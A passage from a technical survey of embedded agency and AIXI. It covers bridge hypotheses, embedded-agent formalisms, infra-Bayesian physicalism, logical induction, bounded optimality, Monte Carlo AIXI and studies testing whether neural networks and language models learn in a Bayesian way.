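Wyeth and Hutter don't think that ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and suggest that a better-motivated way of rescaling might be preferable. However, rescaling fixes joint AIXI's predictions by removing the missing probability, which is also how the universal prior represents an end to the agent's experience. A rescaled agent can still expect an endless run of blank percepts with no reward, but only if it finds a program that predicts one.

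### Bridge hypotheses

AIXI assumes that its percepts are the output of some program, and it can't revise that assumption. Bensinger proposes an agent whose hypotheses instead describe possible worlds, combined with bridge hypotheses about how physical states in those worlds relate to what the agent experiences. Such an agent could learn from other people's brain injuries what might happen to itself, and could consider a world that continues without it.

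Vanessa Kosoy makes the strongest case for separating the two in her 2022 interview with Filan. Physicists can write down simple laws for fields and particles, but those laws don't describe any particular camera. To predict percepts, one of AIXI's programs must also translate fields and particles into the camera's pixels, and that translation is enormously complicated. Occam's razor then applies to the laws and the translation together, with odd results.

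Suppose someone is about to throw a towel over AIXI's camera for the first time. One hypothesis is that the pixels will go black and physics will carry on as before. Another is that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would find the second hypothesis absurd, because the laws of nature don't depend on whether a camera is covered, and describing the camera and towel in terms of particles would take a very long program. But AIXI's programs already produce the pixels, so a rule about all of them being black is short. If the rule took 20 extra bits, AIXI would initially consider the absurd hypothesis only about a million times less likely than the sensible one.

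AIXI's defenders can answer that it would reject this hypothesis as soon as it saw any evidence against it. The loss bound also limits a predictor's total loss from such mistakes. But an agent may not survive its first test of a false hypothesis. "Everything becomes wonderful when the camera breaks" is also a short rule about percepts, and a robot without a good reason to protect its camera might break it to test the rule.

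Kosoy adds that an agent like AIXI can't make sense of questions about what existed before it, such as how it came to be built. That seems too strong. As a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* pointed out, AIXI's programs can model entire universes, with pasts in which the agent doesn't exist. AIXI can use such a model to predict its percepts. But it has no reason to prefer a universe that is simple in itself to one that only makes AIXI's percepts simple to describe.

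Bensinger's proposal remains informal. Xia objects that "let's be more naturalistic" is a slogan and not an algorithm, and that the alternative may have flaws that won't be visible until someone works out the mathematics. Bensinger calls this a completely reasonable worry. Another commenter thinks the main problem is AIXI's goal. If an agent cared about the state of its world-model instead of its incoming rewards, it could find itself in the model and see what an anvil would do to its plans. Bensinger agrees that such goals are desirable, but thinks an agent can't easily have them if all its hypotheses are about its own percepts.

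### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring worked out the mathematics of an agent with no boundary around it. They removed the boundary in two steps. In the first, the agent's program and memory are part of the environment, but a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program. At every step the agent proposes its next program, which the environment may keep, alter or erase.

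No agent can do well in every environment if reward can depend on the agent's program. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward.

In the second step, the environment runs the program as well. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ the contents of its part of the environment at time $t$. Let $\rho$ be the best available model of the environment, $u$ a score for histories and $\gamma_t$ the weight of time $t$. The value of a history is then

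$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

and the best agent is the program $\pi_1$, of at most some fixed length, with the highest $V(\pi_1)$. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future action, but here the only maximum is over initial programs. Once the world starts running, everything the agent does follows from the environment's own laws. There are no separate actions or percepts, and there is no need to set a limit on the agent's thinking time, because the environment determines how much it can compute.

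Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and it scores 1 for each moment that the heart survives. Other patterns may drift in from outside and destroy the heart. If the square is large enough, the best initial pattern may have to detect these patterns and move out of their way. The heart could leave the original square, and after a while it may be unclear which cells belong to the agent and which to its surroundings.

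An anvil poses no special problem in this framework. An initial program that destroys itself early will usually get a low score, so the best program will tend to avoid doing so if it can. The framework leaves open whether the best program also understands that it is part of the world. Orseau and Ring likewise say that it may or may not deal with self-reference, to whatever extent is useful in its environment.

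The definition achieves this generality by leaving almost everything to $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know too little about it. Building the best agent would require a good model of the universe and a way to search through all possible initial programs. This is why Wyeth and Hutter object that the theory makes too few assumptions. AIXI's definition, by contrast, describes a way of learning and planning that we can study without knowing which world the agent is in. Kosoy says the approach never became very popular, but *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* still has successors. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) likewise treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, and requires the environment to be able to run any algorithm.

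### Finding oneself in the universe

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, gives the agent itself hypotheses about a world with no boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis describes the universe from a bird's-eye view, with no special place for the agent's percepts. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the hypothetical universe where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to perceive the inputs that the code receives there. It can then compare those inputs with what it does perceive.

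In her interview with Filan, Kosoy explains how this removes the need for complicated bridge rules. The agent doesn't need a separate translation from particles to pixels for each hypothesis, because it connects every universe to its percepts in the same way, by searching for its own source code. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the camera goes dark is no longer short, since the laws would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe. The agent can more or less ignore any universe where its code doesn't run.

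Such an agent can also represent its own destruction as an ordinary event, after which the universe continues but the agent's code no longer runs in that place. Orseau and Ring's definition also allows for this event, but only from the viewpoint of whoever selects the initial program. The agent described here can consider it while deciding what to do.

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism because an agent inside the universe can't have an exact model of all of it. Kosoy doesn't expect physicalism to help with every problem of embedded agency. She had no good solution for games in which the players can read one another's source code, and thought one might come from studying agents that do have a boundary.

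Unlike AIXI's definition, physicalism requires the agent to know its own source code, and it requires a precise criterion for when a universe is running that code. Soares pointed out in 2015 how hard it is to define what it means for a program to contain an agent. Physicalism needs a stricter definition, because a universe may contain a recording of the agent's behaviour, or another agent that reasons about the first agent's code, without running that code.

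## Reasoning with too little computation

An agent with little computing power could know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still have no idea whether it will rain tomorrow, because the calculation is far too long for it. AIXI and reflective AIXI can never be in that position because they are logically omniscient, meaning they know every logical consequence of what they believe.

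### What Bayes' rule takes for granted

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will print. You may not know its input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see, and looking at the coin would settle the matter. Or you may know the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result, as when the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and you can remove it just by thinking.

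Probability theory does not allow the second kind. If one statement implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

The problem also affects ordinary learning about the world, because the probability of a hypothesis should change according to how probable it made what happened. Suppose a chemist has two equally likely theories of how a molecule folds, and then sees its shape. The first theory gave that shape a probability of 1/2. The second allows only one shape, but it would take a year to work out which. If it is the observed shape, the second theory should now have a probability of 2/3, and otherwise zero. A chemist who can't wait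 might guess that there is a one-in-ten chance of a match, which gives the second theory a probability of 1/6. The chemist can calculate the 1/6 with Bayes' rule, but needs some other way to estimate the one-in-ten chance.

Scientists regularly learn from calculations of this kind. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's equations when Einstein showed that general relativity explained the discrepancy, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory. A logically omniscient Bayesian would have learned nothing from Einstein's calculation, because it would have raised its credence in the theory as soon as astronomers measured the orbit.

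### Updating on theorems

An agent could try to treat a proof as a kind of observation. It would start with probabilities that violate some logical relations, and update by Bayes' rule whenever it proved something.

It would have to start with such violations, because no computer can calculate probabilities that respect all of logic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable assignment of probabilities can both give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1 and obey the usual rule for adding probabilities. If there were one, a program could go through the statements of arithmetic in order and accept each statement or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one choice would always keep it above zero, and the program could find that choice by calculating both probabilities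 more and more precisely. The program would then give a consistent answer to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

Some limit-computable assignments respect every theorem, but Mercier and colleagues consider them useless in practice because you can't tell at any stage of the calculation how far off the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter take a more favorable view of limit-computability.

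A computable prior must therefore start out uncertain of some theorems. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2018) shows that learning them can make its probabilities much worse. Suppose a computable prior gives no theorem a probability of zero, and gives a statement $x$ a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Then there is always a theorem $t$ whose probability given $x$ is at most 1/2. Otherwise the prior's probabilities could be used to separate theorems from refutable statements, which no program can do.

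Now suppose the agent sees a proof that $x$ implies $t$, which is true because a theorem follows from anything. The update keeps every possibility in which $x$ is false, but keeps those in which $x$ is true only if $t$ is also true. This removes at least half the probability of the possibilities in which $x$ is true, so the odds of $x$ fall by at least half. Ten such proofs would take an agent from 50% to below 0.1%, and a similar trick raises the odds. Someone who presents only correct proofs can push the agent's belief up and down as often as they like, at least until a proof settles $x$ itself.

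Something similar can happen to people. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. People who learn this may trust the axiom less. Demski worried more about agents misleading themselves through the order in which they look for proofs than about malicious teachers.

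Beliefs oscillate wildly when an agent updates on what it proves using the method Demski analysed. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* concludes that this happens in general, but a follow-up to Demski's analysis, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes a Bayesian method by Sam Eisenstat that avoids it. Eisenstat's agent assumes that nature draws statements at random from a fixed distribution $\mu$ and announces each one unless it contradicts earlier announcements by simple true-or-false logic. When the agent sees a proof of $t$, it updates both on $t$ being true and on $t$ having been announced next. Any undecided statement $S$ might come next, so while $S$ is undecided, its probability never falls below $\mu(S)$ or rises above $1-\mu(\neg S)$. If the agent eventually sees every theorem, its beliefs settle on a consistent set of probabilities, whatever the order of the proofs.

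Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of $B$ once it has learned both $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$. Eisenstat's prior already meets this weaker requirement, but it gives most statements little protection. The values of $\mu$ add up to one, so fewer than a hundred statements can have a value above 1%. A commenter on Demski's cartoon version, *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, points out that for any such threshold, the probabilities of all but finitely many statements can still swing across almost the whole range. The agent also never detects that someone is showing it one-sided evidence, and nothing guarantees that its guesses about unproved statements are any good.

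### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI, is designed to make good guesses about whether mathematical statements are true. It uses an imaginary stock market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price each day is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems every day.

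The traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of marking statements true or false that is consistent, by simple logic, with the published theorems. A trader exploits the market if, across all these possibilities and all days, its losses are bounded but its gains are not.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares of one statement at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents. If the theorem prover then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

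A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. This criterion relaxes an older standard of rationality. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person's probabilities should never allow a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the person is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the person doesn't can always arrange such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet the older standard. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers whose strategies run in polynomial time, and it may lose a limited amount even to them.

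The digits of pi show how the criterion leads to sensible probabilities. Suppose each day brings a new claim that some extremely distant digit is a 7, and no fast program can predict these digits better than by guessing. If every new claim cost 15 cents, a trader could sell a share of each and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining an average of 5 cents per share. By staking only a small part of its capital and waiting for the theorem prover to settle earlier bets, it could gain without limit while risking a fixed sum. If the price were 5 cents, buying would be just as profitable. The criterion therefore requires the price to approach 10 cents. If some fast program could identify digits that were more likely to be 7s, another trader would use it, and the price of those claims would have to rise.

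This explains why 1/10 is a reasonable probability for a digit that one has no time to calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for setting the prices. Each day it adds another program to a list of traders and combines the list into one trading firm, with limits on how much each program can lose. It then searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change continuously as prices change. Consider the statement "Today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is low, the statement is true and worth buying, and if the price is high, it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market without a stable price, but one that switches gradually must pass through a price at which it does neither.

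### What logical induction guarantees, and when

Many properties follow from the one criterion. In the long run, prices behave as follows:

| Kind of statement | Price |
|---|---|
| Theorems that a fast program can list, however long their proofs | Approaches $1 |
| Claims that look random to any fast method, a tenth of which are true | Approaches 10 cents |
| "This program will stop within a trillion steps", for a list of programs that never stop | Approaches zero |
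| "Today's price of this statement is below 80 cents" | Approaches 80 cents |
| "Arithmetic is consistent" | Settles strictly between zero and $1 |

The first row means that the market learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements before the theorem prover can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to confirm it for the thousandth input may be to run the program for centuries. A logical inductor will eventually recognise the pattern and become confident about each new input as soon as it comes up. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

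But these guarantees hold only eventually, with no bound on how long that takes. One could replace the prices on the first million days with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make an infinite profit in a million days.

There is also no general way to calculate, for every theorem and every level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. If there were, you could determine whether any given statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price is ever at or below a level after that level's calculated day. The price of a statement that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually fail this check. The search would therefore always end with the right answer, which is impossible because no program can decide in general which statements are theorems.

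Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". It also has no way to focus on a chosen problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It finds new theories by trying every fast method of spotting patterns, so it offers little insight into how Einstein arrived at his theories.

Another gap is that an agent comparing its options must ask what would happen if it did something that its program logically will not do. Logical inductors aren't guaranteed to give sensible answers to such questions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that this pays more. Given enough time, it always finds one. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the $5, so "it takes the $10" is false, and a false statement implies anything, including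 that taking the $10 pays nothing. Löb's theorem turns this circular reasoning into a valid proof. Extra computing time does harm here, because an agent that stopped searching sooner would have taken the $10.

Logical induction remains a standard reference for this problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way for agents that can read each other's source code to decide whether to cooperate. A simpler agent cooperates only if it proves within a time limit that the other will too, and a search that stops just short of a proof doesn't help it. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the other's cooperation while the search was still running. Mercier and colleagues, who don't mention logical induction, end by calling for a computable probability function that learns logically. Logical induction comes close, but it provides a series of such functions, one for each day, and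 each may be inconsistent.

### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, makes no demands on an agent's beliefs. It starts with a particular machine $M$ and asks which program would do best on it. Let $\mathcal P_M$ be the set of programs that fit on the machine, $w_\mu$ the weight of environment $\mu$, and $V(p,M,\mu)$ the expected score when $M$ runs program $p$ in that environment. The bounded-optimal program is

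$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal P_M}\;\sum_\mu w_\mu\,V(p,M,\mu)$$

AIXI's formula selects an action and ignores the computation needed to find it. This formula instead selects a program, and a program that runs for too long before acting scores lower because the environment changes while it runs.

Suppose a program that searches for $t$ seconds finds the right move with probability $1-2^{-t}$, earns 1 point if it does, and loses 0.05 points for every second it takes. Its expected score is 0.725 after three seconds, 0.7375 after four and about 0.719 after five, so it should stop after four. A program that took one second to work this out and then searched for four would score only 0.6875. The best program is therefore written to stop after four seconds, and it may not contain the reasoning that shows why four is best.

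In this theory, the designer must choose the environments, their weights and the score, and then find the best program. A machine with one kilobyte of program memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible programs, and the definition doesn't indicate which are worth trying. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to Orseau and Ring's outside designer applies here too, since a human designer is also smaller than the world and has limited time.

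Still, a designer can apply bounded optimality to a small family of programs, such as those that differ only in when they stop searching. Researchers study choices like when to stop as part of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which calculations are worth doing.

In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed that a decision-maker should search only until it finds a good enough option. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), which reviews this tradition, instead keeps the prior, the goals and the Bayesian standard unchanged and examines whether any algorithm can implement them. Such an analysis can show that a standard cannot be met, but a designer would then need another standard for choosing among feasible programs.

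*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) examines the value of saved work, which AIXI's definition leaves out. It measures how much extra information an agent in its current state would need to perform a task to a given standard with a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. An agent with time for only a few divisions needs a hint, such as the number 83. Once it has found and stored the factors 83 and 97, it no longer needs a hint.

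### Models at several levels

A small agent also has to use models that it knows to be false. A builder can treat the ground as flat because the Earth's surface curves away by less than a millimetre over 100 metres. Over 100 kilometres it curves away by nearly 800 metres, so an engineer planning a radio link needs the round model. A Bayesian who considered both models would give the flat one almost no probability after watching a ship sink below the horizon. The flat model's posterior probability reflects how well it fits the evidence, but not how much calculation it saves.

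MIRI's essay argues that standard probability theory has no good account of when to switch between such models. The theory also doesn't explain how an agent should interpret a conflict between them. The conflict may be harmless, as it is for the builder, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. To find out which is the case, the agent has to use computation it was trying to save.

The choice of model also affects an agent's goals. People care about friends, homes and health, none of which appears in a description of the world in terms of particles. MIRI suggests that caring about things at this higher level helps to keep human values stable, because people's model of physics can change completely without affecting the terms in which they state what they want. It is less clear what should happen to an agent's goals if the coarse model used to state them changes.

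When an agent changes its theory of the world, its goal sometimes has an obvious translation into the new theory. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. An agent whose goal was to keep caloric in a house could adopt the modern theory and keep the house warm. But suppose its goal was to balance a patient's four humours, the bodily fluids that ancient medicine used to explain health. Modern medicine has nothing that corresponds to this balance. The agent might aim for the patient's comfort, a long life or normal blood tests, and these can conflict. Evidence about the body won't determine which of them its original goal meant.

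Like Soares's diamond-maker, this agent faces an ontological crisis. Small agents are likely to face such crises more often than large ones, because they have to start with coarse models, state their goals in terms of those models, and replace the models as they learn.

### Disagreeing with one's future self

Bayesian updating keeps an agent's beliefs accurate and its plans consistent from one day to the next. A Bayesian's probability today is the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by their likelihood, so it can never predict which way it will change its mind.

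Suppose another agent gives a conjecture a probability of 50% on Monday, but its update rule is certain to raise this to 80% on Tuesday. On Monday it will sell for 50 cents a share that pays $1 if the conjecture is true, and on Tuesday it will buy the share back for 80 cents. It loses 30 cents whether or not the conjecture is true. If it foresees this on Monday, it should be willing to pay up to 30 cents to stop itself from trading on Tuesday. MIRI warns that embedded agents can't be Bayesian in the standard sense, and that non-Bayesian agents tend to come into conflict with their future selves.

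Logical induction shows that they don't have to, at least where beliefs are concerned. For a statement $\phi$ and a later day $m$, a logical inductor's price on day $n$ comes to satisfy

$$\mathbb P_n(\phi)\approx\mathbb E_n\big[\mathbb P_m(\phi)\big]$$

where $\mathbb E_n$ is its expectation on day $n$. It also trusts its later judgement. Told that it will one day give a claim a probability above 95%, it already gives the claim roughly that much. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list this trust among the criterion's main consequences. There is a sensible exception for statements about the later price itself, where the agent may know that its future self will be caught in a paradox. But like the other guarantees, this one has no starting date, so it doesn't rule out a costly conflict next Tuesday.

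An agent can also trust its later beliefs and still disagree with its earlier plans. Suppose a reliable predictor makes you an offer that depends on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid if the digit had been even. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you have calculated that the digit is even, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing.

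Bayesian agents have the same problem if the offer depends on a coin toss, so better updating wouldn't remove it. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory handles the coin toss by having the agent follow whichever policy looked best before it saw anything. "Before" is harder to define when the offer depends on a digit of pi, because the agent must do some reasoning to evaluate the offer, but with enough reasoning it would already know the digit. Demski and Garrabrant call the extension of Dai's theory to such cases logical updatelessness, and list it among the main open problems for embedded agents.

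## Whether working systems behave like approximate Bayesians

Demski and Garrabrant agree that AIXI explains approximate Bayesian updating, but only experiments can settle whether AI systems do it. Researchers have built a small agent based on AIXI, and have tested whether neural networks update like Bayesians without being designed to.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) described the first direct approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. The approximation keeps the form of AIXI's formula but replaces the two parts that no computer can carry out. It uses a mixture of small tree-shaped models instead of a mixture of all programs, and it samples possible futures instead of searching through all of them.

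The agent receives its percepts as bits. Each model in the mixture is a tree that gives a probability for the next bit based on the most recent bits. The smallest tree gives a single probability regardless of those bits, and a slightly larger one gives one probability after a 0 and another after a 1. At each leaf, the agent estimates the chance of a 1 by counting which bits have followed the same recent bits before. If it has counted $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, its estimate is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$.

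There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the agent looked back between 32 and 96. It could still average over all the trees exactly, using a method from data compression called context-tree weighting. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, gives the rule:

$$P_w^n=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{kt}}^n+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

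Here $P_{\mathrm{kt}}^n$ is the probability that node $n$'s estimates assign to the bits seen there. The first term treats the node as a leaf, and the second splits it by looking one bit further back. Because each possible split halves the weight, large trees start with less weight than small ones, much as long programs do in AIXI's prior. A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the agent doesn't have to list the trees.

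Suppose the trees can use at most the previous bit, and the agent predicts eight bits of a strictly alternating sequence. The tree that uses no previous bits gives those eight bits a probability of about 0.001, and the tree that uses the previous bit gives them about 0.075, so the odds are now 70 to 1 in favour of the larger tree.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one listen, opening the door more likely to hide the gold has an expected reward of −6.5. After two listens that agree, the agent should be 97% sure where the gold is, and the expected reward is about +6.7. A player who always listens until one answer has come up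 two more times than the other averages about 1.08 per cycle, and the agent averaged 1.12 over 5,000 cycles.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse looking for cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
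| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The score at rock-paper-scissors is the best possible, and achieving it takes a non-obvious strategy. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper.

The largest test was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

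These results show that AIXI's formula can serve as a template for a working agent. But much of the agent's performance came from context trees, which were developed in compression research and not suggested by the formula. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much cruder one, the scores barely changed in most of the games. The context trees are also the agent's main limitation, since it does badly wherever a short stretch of recent bits is a poor guide to the next one. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

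The agent also lacked AIXI's ability to decide for itself when to explore. Limited computing power let it look only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so it overlooked information that would be useful later. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random much of the time while it learned. In tic-tac-toe, it still chose about 61% of its moves at random after 500,000 cycles. Their argument that its average reward approaches the optimum covers only environments in which every mistake can be undone, so it doesn't extend to the traps that AIXI's defenders want to study. Also, nothing the agent did in these games could affect the computer that ran it.

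### Networks trained on random programs

A network can become approximately Bayesian without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose a trainer repeatedly picks an environment $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture with prior weights $w_\nu$. If the environments are random programs for a universal machine, the mixture is Solomonoff's predictor.

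In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of neural network, in three sizes, on 64 million sequences each of up to 256 symbols. Their cleanest test used sequences from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions. The largest Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, matched those predictions almost perfectly. So did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

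The LSTMs still predicted well on sequences of 1,024 symbols, but the Transformers failed. Bayes' rule works the same way at any length, so the Transformers had learned a method that matched it only at the lengths used in training.

Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's answer for the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and compared the networks with a loose limit on the loss, based on shortened versions of the programs. Every network did better than this limit. Transformers trained on program output also became slightly more accurate at tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the networks came close to Solomonoff's mixture, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share its universality.

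A network that comes close on average may still lack the guarantee that makes the mixture attractive. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor $\rho$ whose expected total log loss is at most $\eta$ bits above that of the mixture. In an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$, its expected loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is at most

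$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

The first term is familiar from the loss bound, but the second can be very large. Suppose the mixture gives the beginning of a sequence a probability of one in a million. A predictor could guess at random for the 1,000 symbols after that beginning and copy the mixture everywhere else. On average this adds only a thousandth of a bit to its loss, because the beginning is so rare. But in the environment that always produces this sequence, the predictor loses 1,000 bits on those symbols, whereas the exact mixture would lose about 20 bits in total if that environment's prior were also about one in a million.

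Li and Teng prove that the worst-case bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Averaged over environments according to their prior weights, the extra error is at most proportional to $\eta$. Trainers can protect performance on a rare but important kind of task by including more examples of it. An agent has less protection than a predictor, because its own actions may take it into situations that were rare in training.

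### Testing language models against Bayes' rule

Language models can learn from examples in their prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Nobody chose an explicit prior when training these models, so there is usually no exact Bayesian answer to compare them with. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) therefore tested a property that must hold for every Bayesian who is sure that the order of the data doesn't matter.

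Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A Bayesian that treats the order of the patients as irrelevant gives the same forecast for patient 51 as for patient 100. If it fills in the missing results by sampling from its own forecasts, its forecast for patient 100 may rise or fall, but the average change must be zero, because otherwise it would be learning from data it had made up.

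Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, the results of biased coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, or short records of symptoms and diseases, and had them continue the data. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed the tests for Bayesian behavior when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were much more common when the models generated 100 more. On the bell-curve data, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as data accumulated. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

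The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps, which is why Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations. The test also applies to a narrower kind of Bayesian than AIXI. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs for which order matters, so after 010101 it expects a 0 next and a 1 after that. But after many random coin flips, it should put little weight on such programs, so the mixture's breadth can't easily explain a large drift.

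Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that reordering the examples changes a model's predictions, and attribute this to how Transformers encode position. They find that the predictions are still closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a forecaster who simply projects the observed frequencies. After two heads in two flips, that forecaster would be certain of heads, while a Bayesian using the estimator from Monte Carlo AIXI's trees would give heads a probability of 5/6.

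The Transformer design doesn't itself prevent accurate updating. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small Transformers, trained on problems that had a known posterior and couldn't be solved by memorising, came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact answer. Simpler networks of the same capacity had much larger errors.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that training can also produce more than one Bayesian strategy. In one of their experiments, a Transformer saw balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, each with its own mix of colours. A memorising Bayesian works out which urn the balls came from, while a generalising one allows for any mix. The network behaved like the memoriser when there were few urns and like the generaliser when there were many. With an intermediate number, it behaved like the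 generaliser early in training and like the memoriser later.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating training itself as Bayesian updating between the two strategies. After $N$ steps of training, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr)$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two strategies, estimated by compressing their code and data. The second term is a preference for simplicity modelled on Solomonoff's prior. After fitting only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, they predicted the networks' outputs very well in three kinds of task. For example, they explained 97% of the variance in linear regression.

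This strongly supports a Bayesian description of small networks, since three numbers had to fit many training runs. But the evidence covers only sequences like those in training, and only two strategies, both already known to match what the networks did. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian "depends on the assumptions". A generaliser looks non-Bayesian if we take the $D$ urns as its prior, but Bayesian if we allow it a preference for simple strategies.

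### What reasoning and code change

Falck and colleagues tested models that answered at once. Newer models can write out long chains of reasoning first, and this makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested both ways of answering, using imaginary protein experiments so that the models couldn't rely on memorised facts. Each of five invented worlds had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and the model had to update after each result and choose the next experiment.

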